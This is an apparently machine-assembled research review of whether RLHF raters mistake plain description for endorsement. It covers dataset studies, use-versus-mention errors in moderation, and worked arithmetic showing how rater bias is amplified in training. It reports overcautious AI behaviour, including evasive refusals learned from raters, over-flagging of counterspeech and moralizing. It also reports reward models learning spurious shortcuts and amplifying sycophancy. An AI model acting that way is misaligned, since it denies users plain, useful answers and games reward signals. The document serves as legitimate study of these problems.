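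Chatbot Arena's voters disliked cautious framing even more than PRISM's raters did. They were probably reacting to evasion, since the cautious framing in the table includes disclaimers and noncommittal wording, and voters also strongly disliked refusals. If so, they would favor a plain description over a softened one. The penalty could instead reflect a dislike of reporting, because the same feature includes third-person attribution, such as "critics argue that", which writers use to report a view without endorsing it.

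In HH-RLHF, by contrast, answers that avoided emotion and moral judgment did slightly worse. Of the effects in the table, this one best fits the idea that raters penalize plain description, but it has other possible explanations. The feature combines moral judgment with emotion, so the effect could come from raters who like warmth. In the harmlessness part, the moral judgments were probably often about something the user wanted to do. If a user asks for help with a robbery, a reply that calls robbery wrong is likely to be the one that refuses to help, and raters would consider it less harmful because it refuses.

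Two features in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with many harmful requests, somewhat resemble the condemning and softened versions. Answers with strongly evaluative, emotional language about the user's behavior or situation won about 51% of the time, as did answers with soft, euphemistic language. Only 7 of the dataset's 16 features predicted raters' choices, and these two almost certainly weren't among them because their effects are so small. These raters seem to have cared mainly about whether the model helped with something harmful.

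### Disagreement about moral commentary

The largest effect in the table is against answers that recast the question in ethical, philosophical or systemic terms, which suggests that Community Alignment's raters dislike moralizing. Movva and colleagues estimated that this coefficient averaged 0.39 across annotators, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the coefficients follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, only about 4% of annotators leaned toward such answers.

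But the feature also rewards concrete, practical suggestions, and raters may have cared more about those. A related result is also easy to misread. Answers that emphasized environmental sustainability won only about a third of the time, even though 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. One user who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event was told to put sustainability first. Raters who reject that answer may still want a moral comment in an answer about child labor, where it is much more relevant.

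Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, found a stronger preference for ethics. They listed 40 traits and had a language model decide which of two responses showed more of each. They compared its decisions with the human choices using a version of Cohen's kappa that converts into a win rate. A kappa of 0.27, for example, means that the response with more of the trait won about 64% of the time. The table gives these win rates for PRISM, Chatbot Arena and MultiPref, a dataset that both experts and non-experts rated.

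| The answer with more of this trait | PRISM | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical considerations | 64% | 66% | 49% |
| Length | 64% | 68% | 58% |
| Optimism | 64% | 70% | 58% |
| Avoidant tone | 41% | 49% | 17% |

Findeis and colleagues found that answers with more ethical considerations won 64% of the time in PRISM, but Movva and colleagues found that answers did better when they avoided moral and political judgments. Length may explain much of this conflict. Adding ethical considerations usually makes an answer longer, and Findeis and colleagues did not control for length, even though longer answers won just as often. In Chatbot Arena, longer answers had an advantage but answers with more ethical considerations did not, so voters there may have liked the added length despite disliking the ethical considerations.

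The two measures also differ in meaning. An answer that explains why people disagree about banning child labor includes ethical considerations without judging anything, so a rater could favor ethical considerations and still dislike moral judgments. The language model's decisions add some uncertainty. One of the researchers checked them on 100 comparisons and picked the same response as the model 86% of the time on average when both considered a trait relevant. But the ten traits checked did not include ethical considerations.

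Optimistic answers did well in all three datasets, as they did in Community Alignment. This suggests that a rater might also mark down the plain version because it is a gloomy account of families with few choices. Adding a sentence of condemnation would not satisfy a rater who wants something more cheerful. If many raters prefer cheerful answers, their ratings push models toward softened answers, while raters who mistake description for endorsement would push models toward condemning ones.

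### The same feature can win and lose

To compare raters more directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model look for the same twelve features in up to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Answers that took a critical stance and emphasized harms did better on Reddit, where the ratings are users' votes on comments, and worse in Community Alignment. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. A developer who found that raters rewarded criticism in one dataset could not assume that raters in another would too.

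Such reversals could come from differences between the raters or differences in what they were rating. Many of Community Alignment's features concern travel, food and leisure, where a critical stance can easily spoil a useful answer. If raters penalize plain descriptions only on certain subjects, as the surgeon experiments by Cao and colleagues suggest, the penalty could disappear in averages across a whole dataset.

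Published averages could hide a preference for moral commentary on certain subjects. In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which one answer adds a moral comment. In 100 of them, the user asked about something like child labor, and raters preferred the answer with the comment 70 times. In the other 900, the user asked about clothes or websites, and raters preferred it 270 times. Overall, they preferred the answer with the comment 34% of the time, and an analyst would conclude that raters dislike moral commentary. Yet they preferred it by more than two to one on the subjects where they are most likely to mistake description for endorsement.

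### Changing a thousand labels

Movva and colleagues also showed that a fairly small group of ratings can greatly change a reward model. On Chatbot Arena, voters' strongest preference was against refusals, which won only about 35% of the time. In the pairs where the refusal feature was most active, one answer typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The researchers swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs, so that the refusal won, and trained reward models on the original and altered data.

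They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a set of questions for which the better answer is known. On the safety questions, the model trained on the original votes was right 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The model trained after 1,000 swaps was right 46.2% of the time, with no measurable change in areas such as math and following instructions. The votes came from two public releases, which contained about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering. A bias confined to a few unpleasant subjects might therefore still affect a reward model, although these 1,000 pairs were the most extreme examples of their kind.

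The researchers could swap the labels because they were confident that a model should refuse those requests. Swapping the label would be harder to justify when a rater preferred a condemning answer to a plain one, since the rater may have had a good reason.

### What the ratings leave out

Movva and colleagues caution that their features may not cause raters' choices, and Findeis and colleagues give a similar warning. In HH-RLHF, for example, answers that explicitly mentioned children won about 54% of the time. Raters probably don't favor such mentions in general, and the mentions may just be more common in answers that are better for other reasons. Moral judgments also tend to appear with refusals, warmth and extra length, any of which could explain why an answer won.

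No published feature isolates the difference between describing something and describing it while condemning it. In PRISM, the feature for avoiding moral judgments also covers avoiding controversial topics, which is close to the opposite of describing them plainly. Two other PRISM features are described in almost the same way, as an impersonal or informational tone without personal opinions, but answers with one of them won about 53% of the time and answers with the other 46%. The two features must differ in a way their descriptions miss, so neither proves what raters think of neutrality.

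Movva and colleagues also analyzed only the responses, not the users' questions, because adding the questions barely improved their predictions on average. But without the question, their features cannot distinguish moralizing from a fair answer to a moral question. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems. That made sense for a study of subjective preferences, but it may have removed some factual questions that call for plain description.

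Raters can show a preference only between answers that differ. If both answers to a question about child labor condemn it, or neither does, we can't tell from the raters' choice how they treat a missing condemnation. Movva and colleagues found that how developers generate answers largely determines which differences a dataset contains. PRISM's answers often differ in whether the model engages at all, while Community Alignment's differ more in the values they emphasize. A contrast between plain and condemning answers could also be present but too rare to get one of the 32 features. When the researchers allowed 128 features for Community Alignment, they found 72 distinct ones instead of 24.

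Random ratings are another problem, though perhaps a smaller one on moral subjects. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* sorts PRISM conversations by whether annotators could plausibly hold a real preference about them. A conversation about how an AI should handle a controversial figure such as Kanye West qualifies, while an exchange of greetings does not.

The most serious gap is that none of these datasets systematically records what stance raters attributed to an answer. The nearest substitute is the written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators gave for their choices. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pair of answers. About 60% mentioned at least one active feature, compared with 33% when randomly chosen inactive features were used instead. The explanations therefore contain information about the choices,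 and a researcher could search them for annotators who said that an answer seemed to approve of something bad.

Such a search would have limits, because people often don't know what influenced them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) separates reporting an impression from identifying the cues that produced it. A rater who writes "this answer seemed fine with child labor" may be reporting an impression accurately, even if the rater can't say which words created it. Such comments would be enough to show that some raters read plain answers as approving. To learn whether a missing condemnation causes this, researchers would need pairs of answers that differ only in whether they include one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports human judgments of responses altered to be vaguer, more flattering or heavier in jargon, but nobody appears to have tested adding or removing condemnation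 in the same way.

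## How often is quoting or reporting harmful speech mistaken for using it?

Content moderation, deciding which posts a social media platform should remove, is the closest field in which researchers have measured this confusion. People often repeat a hateful or false statement to rebut it, and moderators sometimes treat the repetition itself as an offense. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 wrongly labeled about one in ten such rebuttals as harmful. Researchers studying human annotators have found disagreement and bias, but those findings aren't directly comparable with that figure. The evidence applies to preference raters only by analogy, because moderators judge strangers' posts rather than an assistant's answers.

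### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word *bananas* to talk about fruit, while "*Bananas* has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. Whole claims can also be used or mentioned. Someone who writes that a vaccine is an experimental gene therapy uses the claim, and someone who replies that this claim is inaccurate mentions it. Researchers call such replies counterspeech.

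The plain answer about child labor quotes nobody and uses all its words to describe the world, so it is not a mention in this sense. But its readers must also decide whether the writer endorses something unpleasant in the text. Counterspeech should be easier to judge in one respect, since its writers usually say that they reject what they repeat. But it often contains slurs or slanders, which the plain answer does not, and these make it harder to judge.

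### What GPT-4 got wrong in 2024

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, assembled 1,826 pairs of a hateful or false statement and a reply that countered it. They asked language models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech (plus or minus about 9 points) and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It rarely made the opposite mistake. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo mistook mention for use in only 7% to 8% of replies, but it also mistook half of the real misinformation for mention, so its low figure doesn't show that it could distinguish the two.

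The researchers then asked the models to label each text as harmful or not. GPT-4 wrongly labeled 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. When it had mistaken a reply's mention for use, it labeled the reply harmful 15.8% of the time, compared with 4.5% when it had recognized the mention. The first mistake may have made the second more likely, or something in the text, such as alarming vocabulary, may have caused both. For hate speech alone, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 also did not label most of the misread replies harmful, so a reader can misinterpret a text without penalizing it.

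Strong condemnation seemed to help a reply pass. Replies to misinformation that used words like *lying*, *fake* and *misleading* tended to pass, while milder corrections that discussed mRNA or gene therapy were more likely to fail. Subject matter may explain part of this, because the models tended to flag anything about COVID vaccines. Still, a preference rater who rewards the answer that condemns child labor would show much the same pattern.

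Gligorić and colleagues found that better instructions removed many of the errors. One prompt included an instruction that text mentioning hateful language only to debunk it is not hateful. Another gave GPT-4 labeled examples of use and mention. The most effective prompt combined definitions, the instruction and the examples, and had the model reason step by step, before answering, about whether the language was used or mentioned. The table gives GPT-4's results.

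| Prompt | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Hateful posts caught | Replies to misinformation wrongly flagged | False posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Instruction about mention | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| Labeled examples | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| Everything, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The full prompt reduced wrongly flagged replies by 83% for hate speech and 59% for misinformation. With this prompt, GPT-4 missed harmful posts only slightly more often, but GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 27% less misinformation.

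But the hate-speech prompts may have conveyed something narrower than the use-mention distinction. Both of their examples of acceptable mention condemn the hateful claim outright, and in one the writer ends by completely disapproving of "that kind of mindset." The instruction also allows mention when the writer is debunking the claim. A model could follow the prompts by looking for condemnation, and would then have no basis for accepting a text that reports a hateful view without comment.

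### Newer models

A 2026 test has the same weakness. For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote 163 minimal pairs in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, to test systems that detect misogyny. In 72 of the pairs, both sentences contain the same slur. A system got credit for a pair only if it labeled both sentences correctly. The best of five simple classifiers got 82% of the slur pairs right. A leading language model got every pair right, but it had helped write the test, and the researchers call its score an optimistic ceiling.

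Their main example contrasts "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong," which they label harmless, with "She was called [slur]," which they label misogynistic. As translated, the second sentence only reports what somebody said. The language model marked two groups of sentences as borderline because they reported a slur without condemning it, but still gave them the researchers' label. The researchers therefore seem to have treated a missing condemnation as a sign of abuse. If so, a perfect score on this test doesn't rule out the mistake that preference raters might be making.

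In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had trained native speakers label 540,000 real tweets from a single day in September 2022. They then compared several automated systems with these labels. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones.

That result is less bad than it sounds, because only about 0.29% of tweets were hateful. A system that caught all 29 hateful tweets in a sample of 10,000 and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would flag about 100 harmless tweets, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. GPT-5.1's instructions also included no guidance about quotations.

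To find out why the older, specialized classifiers made errors, Tonneau and colleagues read the harmless tweets among the 0.5% with the highest hate scores. The most common kind, 38% of the top-scored tweets, used offensive language without attacking a protected group. Most of the other errors were tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, or whose meaning depended on context or spelling. The researchers give no separate figure for quotation and didn't analyze GPT-5.1's errors this way, so the study shows that the problem persists in ordinary posts but not how often the newest models make this mistake.

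Detailed instructions still seem to help newer systems. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models that read both text and images on Bluesky posts. The models over-flagged less and came closer to human judgments when they were given rules with reasons instead of only category names. The study covered moderation in general, not quotation specifically.

### Human annotators

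People can tell use from mention when the case is clear and they know what to look for. Two annotators checked 160 of the statements Gligorić and colleagues collected, and found only use in the original posts and only mention in the replies. But the researchers didn't test how people would rate the replies for harm. They cite earlier work by Chang and colleagues on online discussions, in which people struggled to tell whether someone was mentioning a fact or stating an opinion. This confusion made conversations more likely to turn uncivil.

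Annotators also often disagree about ordinary hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues had three annotators judge each tweet, and agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.50). In one part of the sample, at least one annotator considered 423 tweets hateful, but all three considered only 103 of them hateful. Some of the others may have been quotations or reports, but the published figures don't count those separately.

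Part of the variation comes from the annotators' own attitudes. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) compared 109 online workers' labels of tweets for hatred of women with experts' labels. Workers' politics, personality, moral integrity and sexist attitudes all affected how often they agreed with the experts and how many tweets they called hateful. The same attitude can raise or lower ratings depending on the text. The paper summarizes a study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators with more racist beliefs saw less toxicity than others did in anti-Black language, but more in African American English.

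Hettiachchi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju that is more relevant to preference raters. Workers read statements on controversial topics and labeled each one "neutral" or "opinionated." Those with strong opinions gave biased labels, even if they were experienced. Asking workers to predict how most others would label a statement made the labels more consistent, although consistent labels could still share a mistake. The experiment suggests that a rater's own convictions could affect a similar decision, such as whether the plain answer about child labor takes a side.

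A more recent analysis gives reason to doubt that simple rules predict who makes the mistake. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined four datasets of harmful language and modeled annotators' traits together with features of the text. In the two datasets analyzed in full, no trait had a clear effect on its own, but traits mattered in combination with wording. In one, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings of offensiveness more than younger annotators'. Older annotators might therefore react more strongly to a quoted slur, but the analysis didn't separate quoted words from used ones.

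### Rules about praise and reporting

Platforms have tried to write the distinction into their rules. Meta used to ban "praise" of terrorist groups and other organizations it lists as dangerous. In 2023 it planned to treat mere references to such groups separately from glorification. Internal material obtained by The Intercept (2023) listed 11 acceptable kinds of reference, including news reporting, condemnation, and neutral descriptions of what a group does. Meta's *DOI Policy Update 2024* (2024) then announced that the company would allow more reporting and more academic and neutral discussion.

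Meta's current rule, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, defines glorification partly as claiming that a group's violence has a justification that makes it "acceptable or reasonable." Neutral discussion includes factual statements that express no positive judgment of the group. Meta gives the example that Al Qaeda is less of a threat than ISIS because it lacks leadership and money. If this standard applied to the answers about child labor, only the approving version would break it, because it calls the practice a sensible choice. Yet Meta also requires people to make their intent clear, and removes posts by default when it is unclear. Condemning the group meets that requirement, but a writer who only describes it may have to rely on the moderator's judgment.

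YouTube makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material that would otherwise break its rules. The context a creator has to add depends on the content. For footage of a robbery, basic facts such as when and where it happened may be enough. For a quotation that calls for racial violence, YouTube's example of an acceptable video "criticizes and condemns" the speaker. Condemnation is the safest option, although YouTube also accepts opposing views and satire. In December 2025, the company clarified that the exceptions can cover material in the public interest (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*).

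### A news report removed as praise

In January 2022, a large Urdu-language newspaper in India posted on Facebook that the Taliban's spokesman had announced the reopening of girls' schools and women's colleges in March. A user began to report the post but never finished, which still triggered an automated check. An Urdu-speaking reviewer then removed the post as praise of a terrorist organization. The newspaper's page administrator appealed, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer agreed with the first. Meta also restricted the administrator's account. The post went into a queue for correcting mistakes, but nobody reviewed it there. Meta restored it only after the Oversight Board, the body that reviews its moderation decisions, took up the case.

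The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) found that Meta's rules had allowed the post, because they permitted reporting on terrorist groups. But the Board also understood why two reviewers had called it praise. Meta had instructed them, in internal guidance, to remove anything that "makes people think more positively about" such a group, and news that the Taliban would let girls study might well do that. The Board pointed out that this definition of praise depended more on the effect on readers than on the writer's intent, and that it covered statements of fact. The guidance didn't define what counted as reporting.

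The reviewers may have mistaken the newspaper's report for an endorsement of the Taliban, or they may have understood it and correctly applied a bad definition of praise. Meta couldn't say which, because it didn't require reviewers to explain their decisions. More careful reading would have helped only in the first case. The Board recommended narrowing the definition of praise and making clear to reviewers that a news report may contain positive statements.

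The error affected more than one post. The Oversight Board later criticized Meta's treatment of the Arabic word *shaheed*, often translated as "martyr." It found that many uses of the word convey no approval, but that Meta's approach could still lead the company to remove posts reporting on violence.

### From moderators to preference raters

Instructions probably influence preference rating too. If a developer asks raters to choose the less harmful answer and defines harm by what readers might come to think, a rater could reject the plain answer about child labor for the same reason that Meta's reviewers removed the news report. Readers' own attitudes probably matter in both settings, though they may shift judgments in different directions.

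Error rates from moderation studies don't carry over to preference rating. A moderator judges one text and removes it only if it seems to break a rule. A preference rater compares two texts under a loose criterion such as helpfulness, and has to prefer one unless ties are allowed. A moderator who faintly suspects that a plain description is an endorsement would probably leave it up, but the same suspicion could decide a rater's close choice between that description and a version that adds condemnation. Moderation studies might therefore understate the problem. They might also overstate it, because a rater may care far more about which answer is useful.

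Seeing a second answer also changes the judgment. The plain answer is obviously neutral next to the approving version, but may seem to be missing something next to the condemning one. A moderator who saw the plain answer alone might notice neither. Anyone reporting an error rate for preference raters would therefore have to specify the competing answer, the subject and the instructions.

Moderation also leaves a better record than preference ratings do. Meta's reviewers gave no reasons, but they classified the newspaper's post as praise, so the Oversight Board knew which judgment to examine. If a rater only chose a condemning version over a plain one, we wouldn't know whether the rater had considered if the plain one implied approval.

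## How does a rater's misreading reach the trained model?

A rater's misreading first affects the reward model, which converts raters' choices into a gap between the scores of two kinds of answer. Training then converts that gap into a change in how often the assistant writes each kind, and can thereby turn a modest bias in the ratings into a near-universal pattern in the assistant's answers. The mathematics is standard and applies to any bias in the ratings. Nobody has measured its inputs for raters who mistake description for endorsement, so the worked example uses invented numbers.

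### From choices to a score gap

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Every answer has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward scores, e is the constant 2.718, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The same formula run backward gives the gap that matches a win rate P, with ln as the natural logarithm:

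r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose the plain and condemning versions are equally good, but 30% of raters misread the plain version as approval and always choose the condemning one. The other 70% have no preference and split evenly. The condemning version wins 30% + 35% = 65% of the time, so the gap is ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62.

The reward model reaches this gap by trial and error, as training adjusts it to make the total loss small. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) describes the usual method, in which each comparison adds a loss of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score. With 65 votes against 35, the total is smallest at a gap of 0.62. A wider gap would reduce the loss on the 65 votes but increase it by more on the 35.

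The calculation uses only the win rate, so the gap doesn't depend on the raters' reasons or how strongly they feel. If 99% of raters chose the condemning version because they were faintly suspicious of the plain one, the gap would be 4.6, far larger than the gap produced by 30% who were outraged.

Collecting more ratings doesn't help. Random mistakes in both directions tend to cancel as the data grow, but mistakes that mostly favor the same kind of answer remain in the average, however many raters take part. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about a different suspected bias, the effect of distressing work on raters' judgment, but it applies here too.

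### From a score gap to a habit

Developers don't simply train the assistant to get the highest score, because it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They maximize the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new model's probabilities for its answers move away from the old ones. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution:

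new probability = old probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

The old probability is the chance that the starting model gives a particular answer to a prompt, and the reward is that answer's score. β (beta) sets the strength of the drift penalty, and has nothing to do with the β in the earlier formula for predicting raters' choices. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. When there are only two answers, Z cancels out:

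new odds = old odds × e^(gap / β)

If the starting model condemns child labor in 5% of its answers about it, the odds of condemnation are 5 to 95, or 0.053. With β at 0.1, training multiplies those odds by e^6.2, or about 488. The odds become about 26 to 1, so the trained assistant condemns child labor in 96% of its answers. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is 3.4, and the assistant condemns it in 15%.

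Some raters dislike moral commentary. Suppose that 30% still misread, 20% always reject the condemning version, and the remaining 50% split evenly. The condemning version now wins 55% of the time. This is the same result as if 10% misread and the other 90% split evenly, because each rater who always rejects the condemning version cancels out one who misreads. The table compares several mixes of raters.

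| Raters | Condemning version wins | Gap | Condemns after training, β = 0.5 | Condemns after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% misread | 52.5% | 0.10 | 6% | 13% |
| 30% misread, 20% reject moral commentary | 55% | 0.20 | 7% | 28% |
| 20% misread | 60% | 0.41 | 11% | 75% |
| 30% misread | 65% | 0.62 | 15% | 96% |

The lower value of β is more realistic. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that if 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, and the model initially gives both equally often, training with β at 0.1 will make it give the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. The same result holds for direct preference optimization, a common method that trains the assistant on the ratings without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to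 Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that with no drift penalty, the model always gives the highest-scoring answer.

The outcome also depends on how often the starting model condemns child labor. If it did so in only one answer in a thousand, the first example would end at 33% instead of 96%. If it never did, training could not introduce the behavior, because any multiple of zero is zero. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes a similar point about sycophancy, that training changes a behavior little when the starting model almost always or almost never shows it. Most assistants have learned from much human writing that condemns child labor, so their starting rate is unlikely to be zero.

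### What the example simplifies

The example has only two possible answers, equal in quality, while a real assistant can write countless answers that differ in many ways at once. In the example, the reward model matches the raters' win rate perfectly, but a real one has limited data and must use the same parameters to score millions of other texts. Training in the example also runs to the mathematical optimum, whereas developers usually stop earlier, which would leave the assistant closer to its starting behavior.

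β also means little without the scale of the scores. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A developer who rescales the rewards before training, as many do, could get a much weaker or stronger effect from the same ratings and the same β.

Experiments on answer length show that training results can follow the formula only loosely. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained small models on three preference datasets that favored longer answers only slightly. On the dataset of general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything besides length. Tripling the drift penalty cut the average to 120 tokens. But on a dataset of conversations, tripling the penalty had almost no effect on length, with averages of 94 tokens before and 97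 after.

The formula may predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size. Shapira and colleagues gave reward models answers that agreed with a user's mistake and answers that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the others. The experiment tested sycophancy, but the same mathematics would apply to a bonus for condemnation.

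### Why the reward model learns the wording

Ratings don't record the raters' reasons, so many different rules could explain why raters keep preferring the condemning versions of answers about child labor. Answers might do better when they end with a moral judgment, contain the word *wrong*, or are one sentence longer. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a feature unrelated to quality can be impossible to distinguish from one that matters, and that collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

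A simple rule about wording is often enough to predict raters' choices. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes length and an overly agreeable tone as shortcuts of this kind, which reward models apply regardless of the prompt. A closing condemnation could become another shortcut. Words of doubt and phrases like "some argue" could too, if raters find them reassuring on contentious subjects.

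A reward model can also learn to favor a phrase because it tends to appear in answers that are better for other reasons. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) summarizes work by Moya and colleagues that traces a model's reliance on irrelevant features to two sources. Winning answers may contain more of the feature on average, or the feature may tend to occur alongside real quality. Endorsement misreading would work through the first source, but the second can operate without any misreading. If the answers that condemn child labor also tend to give more facts about its harms, raters could choose them for the facts while the reward model learns to favor the condemnation.

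Recording raters' reasons might reduce the confusion. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots, argues that better-or-worse labels alone lead reward models to pick up features that merely accompany the preferred behavior. When the researchers added reasons such as "avoids collisions", accuracy in changed conditions was up to 1.5 times that of other methods. A rater's written reason for choosing a condemning answer would be harder to use, because the rater may not know what prompted the choice.

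### Prompts where nobody misread anything

In Puri and Prakash's study, a reward model accidentally learned a side feature. As a harmless comparison for an experiment on dangerous advice, they trained the model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, and the politer answer in each pair was always labeled as the better one. But the politer answers were also 29% longer and contained 37% more hedge words.

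The researchers then tested the reward model on 799 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice, including law, careers and home repair. Before the training, the difference in hedge words between two answers was almost unrelated to the difference in their scores (a correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Afterward, the correlation was 0.26, although there was no mention of hedging in the labels and most of the test questions were not about medicine.

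The training also had a worse side effect, which was that the retrained reward model scored the harmful answer above the sound one in these pairs 9.5% of the time, while the original model never did. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedging may be partly responsible, since the harmful test answers happened to contain more hedge words. Another possible explanation they give is that the politer training answers tended to be less specific and the harmful test answers tended to be more reassuring. For example, one of the politer answers, to a question about afternoon headaches, recommended water, breaks and a doctor but left out the possible causes that the other answer named. The softened answer about child labor loses economic detail in a similar way.

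The result is only an analogy for endorsement misreading, because language models wrote the answers and the researchers assigned the labels. The correlation of 0.26 is also modest, and politeness or a reassuring tone could explain part of it. Still, the result shows that a feature nobody meant to reward can affect scores on subjects outside the training data.

Reward models may also penalize words because of the texts they usually appear in. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Compared with independent human ratings, the models undervalued references to groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people. The researchers think this may be a side effect of training against harmful content. If raters often reject hateful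 answers that name these groups, a reward model could learn to penalize the names themselves.

If a reward model learns to credit condemnation in general, the effect spreads to other subjects but weakens. Suppose 10% of all comparisons concern subjects like child labor, where the condemning answer wins 65% of the time, and raters split evenly on the other 90%. A reward model that doesn't distinguish the subjects will fit the overall win rate of 51.5%. With β at 0.1, the assistant will then condemn in about 9% of its answers on every subject, up from 5%. If the reward model distinguishes the subjects perfectly, the assistant will condemn in 96% of its answers on child labor and won't change elsewhere. Real reward models probably fall somewhere in between, so users might find moral remarks in answers about Roman aqueducts or dog breeding, even though no rater mistook a description of those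 subjects for approval.

### Condemning, softening or declining

If raters mark down plain descriptions, an assistant can score higher by adding condemnation, or perhaps by making the facts vague or declining to answer. Training favors the option with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for drift from the starting model. For an assistant that always gives one kind of answer, that penalty is β × ln(1 / starting share), where the starting share is the fraction of the starting model's answers that are of that kind. The penalty is therefore small for a kind of answer the starting model already gives fairly often, no matter how many words change.

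Suppose the starting model gives the plain version 80% of the time, the softened version 14%, the condemning version 5%, and no answer 1%. As before, 30% of raters misread the plain version and choose any alternative to it, and β is 0.1. Raters choose the condemning version over the plain one 65% of the time, but only the misreaders choose no answer over the plain version. The result for the softened version depends on whether the other raters notice that it leaves out the facts. If they do, suppose they choose it over the plain version 20% of the time. If they don't, they split evenly.

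| Answer | Share before training | Share after, if raters notice the missing facts | Share after, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 3% | 1% |
| Condemning | 5% | 97% | 26% |
| Softened | 14% | Less than 0.1% | 73% |
| Declining | 1% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Condemning is the best option when raters read closely, because it keeps every fact and also satisfies the misreaders. It also makes the answer longer, and many reward models score longer answers higher. When raters skim, softening gets the same reward with less drift from the starting model (0.20, against 0.30 for condemning), because that model was already vague more often than it was moralistic. Declining does badly in both cases, which is consistent with Chatbot Arena voters' strong dislike of refusals, but it could do well on requests that raters consider dangerous.

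Blocking one option can push the assistant toward another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model with an added penalty for long answers. Its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. In the running example, suppose a developer completely suppressed the condemning version but left the ratings unchanged. If raters notice missing facts, the assistant would give the plain version 98% of the time. If they don't, it would give the softened version 99% of the time, so its answers would be vague instead of moralizing.

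## Do raters and reward models favor hedging and moralizing?

Ratings that penalize plain description could teach an assistant to evade, hedge or moralize. Researchers have looked for these habits in raters, reward models and finished assistants, but no study has isolated the effect of mistaking description for endorsement, so the evidence is all indirect, and it differs by habit. Anthropic's raters taught an assistant to evade. Raters and reward models tend to give lower scores to expressions of doubt. Recent models often moralize when they refuse harmful requests, but possibly for reasons that have little to do with raters.

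### How raters taught an assistant to evade

Anthropic's early assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes this behavior to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs.

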